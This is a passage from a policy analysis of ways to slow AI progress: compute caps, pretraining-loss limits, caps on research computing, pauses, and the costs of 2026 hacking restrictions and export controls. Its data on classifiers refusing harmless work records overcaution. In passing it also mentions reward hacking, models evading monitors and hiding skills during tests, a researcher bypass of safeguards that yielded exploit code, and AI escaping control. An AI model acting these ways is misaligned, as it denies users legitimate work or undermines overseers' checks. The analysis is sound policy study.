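A compute limit also could not realistically prevent adversarial fine-tuning. Training one of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/8,000 of what MIRI would allow for the further training of an existing model. A limit low enough to block this would also block student projects.

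In SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), legislators acknowledge that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may come to pose a significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. Aguirre would put an expert virology system under stricter rules even if it were narrow and passive. This targeted restriction would need a regulator who could recognise such a system without relying on its size.

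## Limits on measured general ability and on research computing

A cap on training compute weakens every year, because better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limiting a measured result of training instead, and two members of the AI Futures Project proposed limiting the computing power that companies spend on improving their models. Anthropic announced the same month that it was postponing a training run.

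### A limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, in which a developer trains a model to predict an enormous body of data, or equivalently to compress it. The two are equivalent because a computer can store a token in about −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to it, so well-predicted text takes up little space. A pretraining loss of 0.76 corresponds to 0.76 / ln 2, or about 1.1 bits per token.

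Prediction on this scale plausibly requires general ability. Predicting the last line of a proof requires some knowledge of mathematics, and predicting the next line of a program requires some idea of what the program is for. A model that keeps getting better at predicting all kinds of text has to learn more of what the people who wrote that text knew.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, less than 0.8 for current models and about 0.76 for a newer one. Pachocki links the fall below 0.8 to large gains in cybersecurity and mathematics. Soon after OpenAI switched to the model with a loss of 0.76, solutions to old mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single company chat thread. Pachocki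 expects more transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but he doesn't know what they will be, and perhaps nobody is testing for them.

He therefore wants developers to agree on "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, and then the next limit would apply. His example is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He expects these monitors to become less reliable as models improve.

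A loss limit fixes the main weakness of a compute cap, which is that developers can train better models within the cap as algorithms improve. If a new algorithm reaches the same loss with a third of the operations, a loss limit still stops the developer at the same loss as before. The limit also ends when people achieve a goal rather than on a set date, which gives companies a reason to fund research on monitoring.

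A limit on measured general ability could start to restrict developers soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the faster pace, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months, compared with almost three years at the slower pace.

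The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured it. Recent models train on more code, so their loss on code may exaggerate their general progress. OpenAI also admits it used only a small amount of text. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts that the acceleration is an artefact but doesn't rule it out.

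### The weaknesses Pachocki names

Pachocki himself points out four problems with the measure. One is that each company computes loss on its own data, so the numbers aren't comparable. Even on shared text, the loss per token would depend on how each company divides words into tokens. Suppose two models predict an article equally well, each with a total loss (the sum of −ln p over all tokens) of 1,200. If one company's software divides the article into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,600, the losses per token are 0.92 and 0.75.

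Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. A per-token comparison would therefore make Anthropic's models look much closer to a limit than they are. Measuring per character instead would remove the difference, and OpenAI employees quickly replied that an adjustment would be easy. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, likewise think a third party could put together a shared test set without much trouble.

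Another problem is that nobody knows the lowest possible loss, which must be above zero because some of any text is unpredictable. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 removes half of the loss that a developer could still remove if the floor is 0.60, but only 17% of it if the floor is 0.30. Equal falls in loss may therefore reflect very different gains in ability.

Loss also doesn't show what a model can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's scale. Regulators would so have to choose a limit without knowing which dangers would appear just past it. Larsen and colleagues aren't very worried about this, because they think companies should slow down now whatever the next capability is.

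Pachocki's remaining problem is the most serious. Loss measures only pretraining, and much of the recent progress came afterwards.

### Kaplan's reply

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the proposal and published the company's loss curve. He considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it would make a poor limit on its own.

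His main evidence comes from comparing loss with scores on Anthropic's index of general capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists these figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. This put o1 more than 15 points above GPT-4o at nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5, which relied more on pretraining, had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A minimum allowed loss of 0.89 would have forbidden GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

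OpenAI's history supports Kaplan's point over a longer period. Mowshowitz notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. A limit set in 2023 at slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of that progress. The limit would have been more effective in 2026, when pretraining began to improve quickly again.

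Kaplan also expects companies to manipulate the measured loss. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), he thinks a developer could change its training methods to raise it without weakening the model, at almost no cost. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never produces the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text, because it gives some tokens a probability of zero, but it could still be extremely capable.

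An auditor would notice that trick immediately. Real attempts would be subtler, so Larsen and colleagues want auditors who can read the training code and data, and who can train the model a little further to bring out any ability the company has hidden. Even then, it may be unclear what counts as gaming, because a company might have good reasons to change how it divides text into tokens or to train a model to predict several tokens at once.

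Kaplan's third objection is that a loss limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. If a task's scoring is flawed, such as a test that a broken program can pass, training rewards the model for exploiting the flaw, and the habit may carry over to other work. Anthropic uses thousands of *environments*, or sets of scored tasks, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

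This is a good reason not to limit pretraining alone, but a much weaker reason to leave it unlimited, since a company could agree to limits on both. Pachocki had asked for "other measurements" from the start.

Kaplan would track loss but add three measures: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He suggests using them alongside the waiting period that Amodei proposed. These measures are closer to the dangers than loss is, but they are harder to measure. A developer can follow loss during pretraining, but overall ability becomes clear only once the model is nearly finished. A model that is good at evading monitors might also hide that skill during a test. METR's estimates of how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic varied widely.

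### How much a loss limit would slow progress

Open-weight models make it possible to estimate the effect of a loss limit, because anyone can measure the pretrained model's loss and then test the finished model. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov did this for 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its loss and release date.

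At a given loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so 52% of the progress would have continued without any improvement in pretraining (95% confidence interval 35 to 75%). The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages instead of code, which weakens Ord's objection somewhat. Ivanov concludes that a loss limit could at most halve the pace of progress. In the exposure formula, k would be about 1.9, with a range of 1.3 to 2.9.

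Ivanov isn't sure that this carries over to the leading companies. Under a limit, they would put more money and effort into reinforcement learning, which might then improve faster than it did in these models. On the other hand, developers of open-weight models often train them on answers from stronger closed models. Some of the progress at a fixed loss may therefore have come from other companies' better pretraining, which the limit would stop.

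The limit may also come too late. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further training alone could turn an existing pretrained model into an AI researcher as good as the best human researchers, which could then find ways to build smarter systems. They also worry about overhang, because companies would keep discovering better pretraining methods that they could use as soon as the limit ended, or that a rival could steal. They would still welcome the limit but prefer measures that slow the research itself.

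### Moving computing power out of research

The plan by Larsen and Dean to move computing power away from research on better models is one such measure. It begins with disclosure, since a limit on research computing is worthless if a company can lie about what its chips are doing. Each company would take three steps:

1. *Log every job.* The company records how long each job ran and on which chips, who started it, and which model and data it used.
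2. *Classify the jobs.* It converts the hours on different chips to a common unit. AI systems and people then decide which jobs helped to improve capabilities.
3. *Publish the shares.* It reports how it divided its computing power, and an independent auditor checks the report.

Larsen and Dean define capabilities work broadly to include training better models, running experiments on algorithms, preparing data, and running the AI systems that help with any of these. Work that improves both safety and capabilities also counts, so a company can't escape the limit by pointing to a safety benefit. Some useful safety research would therefore have to compete for the capped share.

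Their example shows how a company might use its computing power before and after the change:

| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Improving capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The company in the example also trains on some of its customers' conversations. If the computing power used for those conversations is counted as capabilities work, the totals rise to 66% before the change and 20% after it.

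Tadepalli's model of software progress gives a rough estimate of the effect. Cutting research computing from 64% to 19% leaves 30% of the original amount, and 0.30 raised to the power 0.45 is 0.58, so progress would continue at 58% of its former pace if research labour stayed the same. But AI now does much of that labour and runs on the same chips. If AI did all of it, both labour and the pace of progress would fall to 30%. The actual pace would probably be between 30% and 58%, a larger slowdown than Ivanov estimates for a loss limit. The cut would slow reinforcement learning as well as pretraining.

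The estimate that the plan would delay rapid self-improvement by about a year assumes a somewhat stricter cap of 15%, beginning in January 2027. A cap set as a fixed share of a company's computing power allows more research computing as the company buys more chips. If its computing power doubles every year, 19% of the total after 21 months will equal 64% of the original total. Research would still be slower than without the cap, but it wouldn't stay at its reduced level.

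A related problem, according to AI Futures Project, is that capping research at a constant share of compute gains most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak, rather than later, when time is worth most. Tightening the cap as models improve would address this. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) would ideally combine the cap with a rule that companies may use only older models for AI research. The cap would slow research immediately, and the rule would matter more as AI took over the work.

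### Checking what the chips are doing

Classifying jobs is the hardest part. A company could describe capabilities research as safety research, or hide some of its chips. Larsen and Dean admit that a company determined to cheat could defeat their basic logging scheme, but they think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that meant six percentage points of all computing power, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%.

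AI Futures Project's earlier plan for the United States relies less on this judgement. It suggests that companies spend at least 70% of their computing power on customers and at least 25% on safety research, and publish the code and results of that research. A company that disguised capabilities work as safety research would then pay for it and give the benefits to its competitors. However, a company might keep its best algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to its real models. The plan would therefore start with a safety share of perhaps 5% and allow exceptions to the publication rule.

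Serving customers creates another loophole. A company could sell an outside firm access to its model, have the firm use the model to produce training data, and then buy that data. AI Futures Project would forbid companies from buying AI-generated data or training on customers' data.

Disclosure has some support within the industry. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of computing power as one of three things the public should be able to follow, and gives a snapshot of the company's own figures. Anthropic says independent evaluators inside the company will monitor such figures. It is worth watching whether they get the access to do so, because Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how it divides its computing power. Competitors have little reason to slow down in response to figures they can't trust.

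### Why not a tax, a moratorium or a pause?

Other proposals for a general slowdown, such as taxes on tokens, moratoriums on data centres and six-month pauses in training, are easier to explain to voters. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero considers these three unattractive on their own. Calero argues that a slowdown should move slowly through the range of capabilities where preparation does the most good, avoid needless damage, and change as evidence comes in. It should also target the part of the AI industry that a particular risk comes from.

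Token taxes are poorly suited to slowing research. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose them as surcharges on the use of AI models, collected at the point of sale, to address economic harms such as lost tax revenue from human work. A company doesn't sell tokens to its own researchers, so a tax on sales wouldn't apply to their work. It might encourage the company to move chips from customers to research, the opposite of what Larsen and Dean want.

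A moratorium on new data centres would at least limit the supply of computing power. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) reports that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed one in Congress, and that at least twelve states have introduced their own proposals. But a moratorium would block new data centres that serve hospitals as well as those that train the next model. Companies could also continue their research in the data centres they already have and pass the shortage on to customers.

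Calero would instead put a hard cap on the total computing power a company may use for research and development, with a progressive tax below the cap. A separate cap on individual training runs would be a backstop against evasion. The hard caps are for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as misalignment or catastrophic misuse, and the tax is for harms that grow gradually. Calero would also tax the use of highly capable AI to slow job losses, since these come from using AI and not from research.

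A company can loosen a limit on the share of its computing used for research by buying more chips, but it can't do this with a limit on the amount. A limit on the amount also leaves small developers alone until they reach the threshold. But it becomes weaker as chips and algorithms become more efficient, unless regulators keep lowering it. The tax would need frequent adjustment too, because a company that expects enormous profits from a better model may simply pay it. Calero isn't convinced that a slowdown is desirable now, and offers the plan for use if the evidence of danger becomes strong enough.

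Unlike a moratorium, a six-month pause in training runs would stop the most visible part of AI development but let the research behind it continue.

### Why a six-week delay gains only days

Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining its next model is a small example of such a pause. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. But Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the postponement delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

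The effect is so small because Anthropic continues its research during the six weeks. Its staff can test new methods on small models and improve existing models with reinforcement learning. The large run that starts in January can use what they learn, so it should produce a better model than a run started in November would have. That model arrives about six weeks late, but by then Anthropic has nearly caught up with where it would otherwise have been.

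The company mainly loses the help the new model would have given its researchers during the wait. By the formula for a waiting period, a loss of 2 to 3 days out of 42 corresponds to a new model that speeds up research by 5 to 8%. If Anthropic had stopped all its capabilities research for six weeks, it would have lost close to the full 42 days.

The delay also happens only once. Lifland expects that Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for research will achieve more if the company repeats it with every model. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that the 14-day wait would delay ASI by 37 days.

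The modelled delay leaves out the work of the employees Anthropic moved to alignment and similar projects. In the exposure formula, their work could bring the defence forward. If it did so by even a week, it would reduce exposure by more than the 2 or 3 days by which the danger moved back.

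## What each approach costs in lost benefits

A limit that delays dangerous capabilities also delays some medicines, scientific results and tools for defenders. The main argument for restricting only particular capabilities is that it delays fewer of these benefits, but this approach also leaves more of the danger in place.

Suppose a general delay removes risk worth R and costs benefits worth B, measured in the same units. A targeted restriction removes only a share c of that risk, at a share s of the cost. (These letters are unrelated to those in the exposure formula.) The net gain is R − B from the general delay and cR − sB from the targeted restriction, so targeting is better when

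(1 − s)B > (1 − c)R.

The left side is the benefit that targeting saves, and the right side is the risk it fails to remove. The table uses the invented values B = 10, c = 0.6 and s = 0.1.

| Risk removed by a general delay (R) | Net gain from the general delay | Net gain from targeting |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 | 2 |
| 12 | 2 | 6.2 |
| 22.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 30 | 20 | 17 |

The same inequality can be used to decide whether to add a general delay to an existing targeted restriction. The delay would remove both the remaining risk, (1 − c)R, and the remaining benefits, (1 − s)B.

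The share c may well fall as the risk grows. Suppose 12 of the 30 units of risk in the last row come from misuse, and the other 18 come from AI systems escaping human control, which restricting particular skills does not prevent. Targeting then gains only 6.2, while the general delay still gains 20. But R counts only the risk that a delay removes. If people waste the extra time and a general delay removes only half of a risk of 30, the delay gains 5, compared with 17 for targeting in the table.

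### Gradual adoption and barred sectors

Most economic models of this trade-off treat AI as a single technology that a society can adopt faster or slower. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, divide the economy into sectors, so their model can represent targeting too. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. The damage grows with the technology's power. A sector should adopt the new technology when

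extra output now > μ × λ × η × (loss from being stuck with it after a disaster).

Here μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it arrives if so, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. As years pass without a disaster, μ falls and more sectors should adopt AI.

In their example, μ starts at 20%, a disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, and half the sectors that have adopted the new technology can't switch back. The damage is one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%, and by their formula only 3 to 5% of sectors should have adopted. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%.

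At 3.8% growth, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A more promising technology should spread more slowly, because it could also do more damage and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This holds only when the damage would exceed the benefits, and in sectors where the damage is small, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, companies adopt a new technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage it causes. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-written disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. A uniform tax on the technology slows every sector but can't change the order. They also consider a "regulatory sandbox", which bars the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set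 date and leaves the others free. They prove that some sandbox is always better than no regulation, and find that combining one with a uniform tax is better than either alone.

The model thus supports combining a general slowdown with a targeted restriction, but both apply to the use of AI. In the model, the technology improves at the same rate whatever regulators do, so the results are little help in evaluating a cap on training. The sandbox also requires regulators to know roughly which sectors are dangerous. It is much more like a company withholding hacking tools from the public than a government limiting the size of AI models.

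Acemoglu and Lensman assume that wider use of a technology doesn't change how fast people learn about its danger. Gans, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that regulators learn from real use. Faster adoption is then generally better because it reveals harms sooner, and the case for it is stronger if people can reverse adoption.

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo model a technology whose effects can be learned both by using it and by waiting. They prove that a regulator gets the best worst-case result by capping how much a company may scale up the technology in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence arrives. The company in their model is more eager to expand than society is, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. So if it chooses to stay below the cap, that is good for society too,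 and the regulator doesn't need to know what the company has learned. Of the policies with this worst-case guarantee, the cap is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon later. This supports slowing AI as a whole, but the technology in the model is either good or bad as a whole, so the regulator has no option to restrict only part of it.

### When the possible loss is everything

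*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of human extinction. A planner chooses how long to run it. According to the summary in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

An invented example shows why. Set today's consumption at 1, and suppose that a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. The value of a year with consumption C is

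u(C) = 6 + (C^(1−γ) − 1) / (1 − γ),

or 6 + ln C if γ = 1. A higher γ means that extra consumption loses its value faster. If extinction has a value of 0, the highest risk of it worth accepting in return for consumption C is 1 − 6/u(C).

| γ | Highest acceptable risk for 10 times today's consumption | For 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 54% |
| 2 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 8% | 8% |

When γ is above 1, the utility of consumption, u(C), has a ceiling, so even enormous wealth hardly raises the acceptable risk. But Jones found that people should tolerate far more risk if AI also reduces deaths from other causes. His model has only one kind of AI, so it can't compare restricting specific capabilities with slowing AI as a whole. It does suggest that a restriction preserves most of the benefits that could justify the risk if it leaves medical research alone, but perhaps few of them if it preserves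 only economic growth.

Results in this field can be fragile. Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024) extends Jones's model to include pauses during which safety improves. In 2025 Houlden found an error in the code for the pause results. The corrected version showed that pausing was optimal in some cases after all.

### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

Bostrom's paper counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it succeeded, it could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it immediately carries a risk x of killing everyone, the launch lengthens the average life when

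(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. This startling figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the cutoff would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make the launch safer. The best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or zero if that is negative. Here p is the risk of an immediate launch, r is the continuous rate at which research reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400.

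With an initial risk of 20%, the formula gives no delay if research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, because waiting would reduce the risk too little to be worthwhile. The best delay is about 8 months if research removes 10% a year, 2.6 years at 50%, and 1.3 years at 90%. It is shorter at 90% than at 50% because very fast research removes most of the risk sooner.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, because researchers can then study that system directly. He therefore favours moving quickly until then and pausing for some months or a few years before full use. This pause would be general, but much shorter and later than most supporters of a slowdown want. Under his formula, there is reason to slow down now only if current safety research is reducing the risk quickly.

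One of his variations strengthens the case for treating medicine separately. If people became confident that other treatments would soon cut age-related decline by 90%, society could wait 50 years for safer superintelligence with no more deaths than a wait of less than 10 years would cause now. He notes that less advanced or specialised AI might provide such treatments. Limiting the most general systems while exempting medical tools could therefore reduce the number of deaths caused by the delay.

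The result depends on whose interests count. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct. He showed in 2003 that if future generations count too, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they reduce the risk of extinction.

### What restricting hacking has cost

The share s has to be estimated from experience, and Anthropic's restrictions on hacking provide the most evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software within weeks. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had caught with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

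Defenders of widely shared software probably lost little from the limited release, because their progress had come to depend on how fast they could patch flaws rather than find them. Serious flaws took about two weeks to patch on average, and some volunteer maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. More partners would mostly have added to the flaws waiting to be patched. But a company whose private software no partner examined gained much less from the release.

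Other defenders had to use public models with safeguards. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 that month, blocked high-risk cyber requests to it, and invited security professionals to apply for exemptions through a Cyber Verification Program. According to Bathgate, in *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, the exemptions cover work such as looking for flaws and attacking a client's defences to test them.

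In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to selected users. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* lists these users as Glasswing partners, the American government and approved biology researchers. Anthropic said that Fable 5 passed requests to Opus 4.8 in under 5% of sessions, including sessions where it was right to block the request. Anthropic also keeps records of all traffic to both versions for 30 days to detect misuse, which may deter users with strict data-handling rules.

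Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. The company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

The lost benefits vary greatly with the kind of work. Anthropic tested several models on FrontierBench, a set of 74 tasks that emphasizes science and engineering, such as computational biology, physics simulation and formal proofs.

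| Model | Calls to the model flagged | Attempts affected | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 42% | 26% | 33.7% |
| Opus 5 | 5% | 4% | 44.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | none | none | 37.5% |

Fable 5 scored lower than Opus 5 here, although Anthropic doesn't consider Opus 5 the more capable model overall. This is probably partly because Fable 5 often fell back to Opus 4.8, which scored only 18.7%. But 42% overstates the lost benefit, since users still got an answer from a weaker model, and these tasks are harder and more technical than most people's work. If s were 0.42 in the opening comparison, a general delay would become the better choice once R exceeded 14.5, instead of 22.5.

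*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that several organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. The fallback rate reached 100% on ProgramBench, a test of rebuilding a program from its compiled form. The exercise is harmless, but it closely resembles how an attacker studies software without its source code.

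Defenders complain about the same kind of overlap. Willison (2026), a software blogger, relays the objection that finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix is the most valuable thing AI can do for security. On this view, removing that ability makes the model worse at repairing software. Box's *What security leaders should take from the Fable 5 Release* advises companies to send security work straight to Opus 4.8, so that a classifier doesn't interrupt Fable 5 halfway through a task. Opus 4.8 still finds real flaws, but at the rate of an older model. Box also wants Anthropic to give more defenders access to Mythos 5.

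Not every tester had these problems. The security company Endor Labs tested Fable 5 on 200 tasks that involved fixing vulnerabilities and saw no safety refusals. A classifier is probably much less likely to flag a request to repair a known flaw than a request to search for new ones.

Anthropic reduced the lost benefits with Opus 5 in July by letting every user search for flaws in source code. It kept blocking the same search in compiled programs, reasoning that defenders usually have their own source code and attackers often don't. Opus 5 blocked significantly less defensive coding than Fable 5, and its classifiers caught nearly as much harmful activity. But the distinction gives little protection to open-source projects, because attackers can read their source code too.

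### The export controls of June 2026

A government restriction on the same skill led to far more lost benefits. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June, three days after the release, the American government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

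Users had therefore lost access to two whole models because of a concern about hacking, including for work in medicine, law and teaching. The defenders Anthropic had vetted also lost Mythos 5. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

The restriction seems to have removed very little risk. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, but others can check it by running the same prompts. Officials who had just learned of the bypass may have feared that it would also work for more dangerous requests.

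For these two models, c was close to 0 and s was 1, the worst possible combination. People could switch to other models for the 19 days, which reduced the total loss of benefits. A restriction can be narrow only if someone can apply it narrowly, and here nobody could separate the users the government wanted to exclude from the rest.

Some of the lost benefits did not return when the controls ended. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless programming. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that Fable 5 scored 54.8% on a software engineering test after its return, about 10 points lower than in June. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%, so the new safeguard removed about half of Fable 5's lead over the older model. Fable 5's results on other professional work hardly changed.

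### What a general limit postpones

Even supporters of slowing AI expect a slowdown to delay large benefits. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die each day worldwide, or about 62 million a year. If AI-developed medicine would eventually prevent one in ten of these deaths, each year that a slowdown delayed it would result in about 6 million more deaths. The one-in-ten figure is invented, but the loss would be very large even if the true figure were one in a hundred.

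Delaying AI by a year doesn't always delay a cure by a year. Where promising drugs are already waiting for clinical trials, better AI may only lengthen the queue, as it did for software patches. Bostrom himself doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would quickly reduce death rates, since new treatments have to pass trials and then reach people around the world. The loss is greatest where researchers have no good ideas to test, as with some forms of dementia.

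Defensive tools are a more recent example. If a general limit had stopped progress at Opus 4.6, Mozilla would have found far fewer of the 271 flaws. Attackers would have found fewer too, so some of this benefit only offset a danger that the same progress created. But a skilled human attacker could have discovered any of these flaws, including those Mythos Preview found elsewhere, some of which had been there for decades.

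Bostrom warns that badly designed rules might slow useful applications with paperwork while doing nothing about the real danger, or that a temporary pause might gradually become permanent. If it did, B would include everything advanced AI could ever provide.

### Power over who may build AI

Carlsmith wants societies to be able to restrain AI, but one of his main worries is that many forms of international restraint would concentrate power. Somebody has to monitor chips, approve training runs and punish those who cheat, to keep anyone from racing ahead in secret. The same body would probably decide who gets exemptions. Bostrom fears that an exemption for national security would move AI from civilian companies into armed forces, with less public oversight and a greater risk of a coup. An international ban without exemptions would avoid this, but enforcing it might lead towards a global totalitarian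 system.

A company that slows down on its own creates much less of this danger, because no one has to enforce the slowdown. A cap on training runs may even weaken the largest companies, because their bigger budgets would give them less of an advantage. But the cap concentrates the power to make and enforce the rules.

Targeted restrictions concentrate power too. In 2026 one company chose which organisations could use the strongest hacking model, and one government cut off every foreign user within a day. Restricted release also gives the selected organisations an ability that others lack, whereas a cap without exemptions withholds the next ability from everyone. The worst arrangement for concentration of power is a general cap that exempts the body enforcing it. MacAskill's proposed international project, which would have a monopoly on the most dangerous training, would have to guard against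 this.

Carlsmith's other main worry is that restraint could give ground to authoritarian governments. How much ground depends on what rivals do. In his example, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival rushes, you have a strong reason to rush as well. If it holds back, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, which is a lot to accept for a better chance of leading the world. Mutual restraint can therefore be stable even when each side acts in its own interest. It fails if one government thinks the danger is imaginary, because that government will rush whatever the other does.

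### Small delays and permanent losses

The usual reply to all these costs is that people can recover from a delay but not from extinction. Carlsmith argues that anyone who opposes restraint, while accepting that humanity might need it to survive, is in effect planning to die in the cases where it is needed. Bostrom answers that people who die of disease during the delay can't recover from it either. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal illness.

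Much of this disagreement comes down to how much safer a year of waiting makes the launch. In Bostrom's model, another year is worth waiting for if it reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than roughly

m₀(1 − p) − m₁.

If the current risk is 20%, the reduction needed is about 1.9 percentage points. Someone who also counts future generations would accept a much smaller reduction. If humanity loses one good year out of 10,000 by delaying a year, a reduction of about 0.01 percentage points is enough to justify the delay.

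Amodei believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if companies spent it on alignment. If a two-year delay reduces that risk by even 5 percentage points, it is worthwhile by either standard. If companies instead spent the time preparing a larger training run, the delay would probably meet neither standard.

The reply is strongest for AI that escapes human control. It is weak for most hacking, because a hospital can usually restore its computers, and a general delay would postpone many cures to prevent repairable damage. Engineered pandemics are a harder case. They would cause irreversible deaths and might be far worse than any cyberattack, but DNA screening and restricted access could reduce that risk without restricting most medical research.

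## Dangers that no list names, and pauses triggered by tests

People can screen DNA orders because they already know that someone might build a virus. Much of the case for slowing AI as a whole rests on dangers that nobody has described so clearly.

1. A targeted restriction affects only dangers that someone has named.
2. New capabilities can appear before anyone names them.
3. Some dangers come from what a model tends to do, and not from any subject it knows about.
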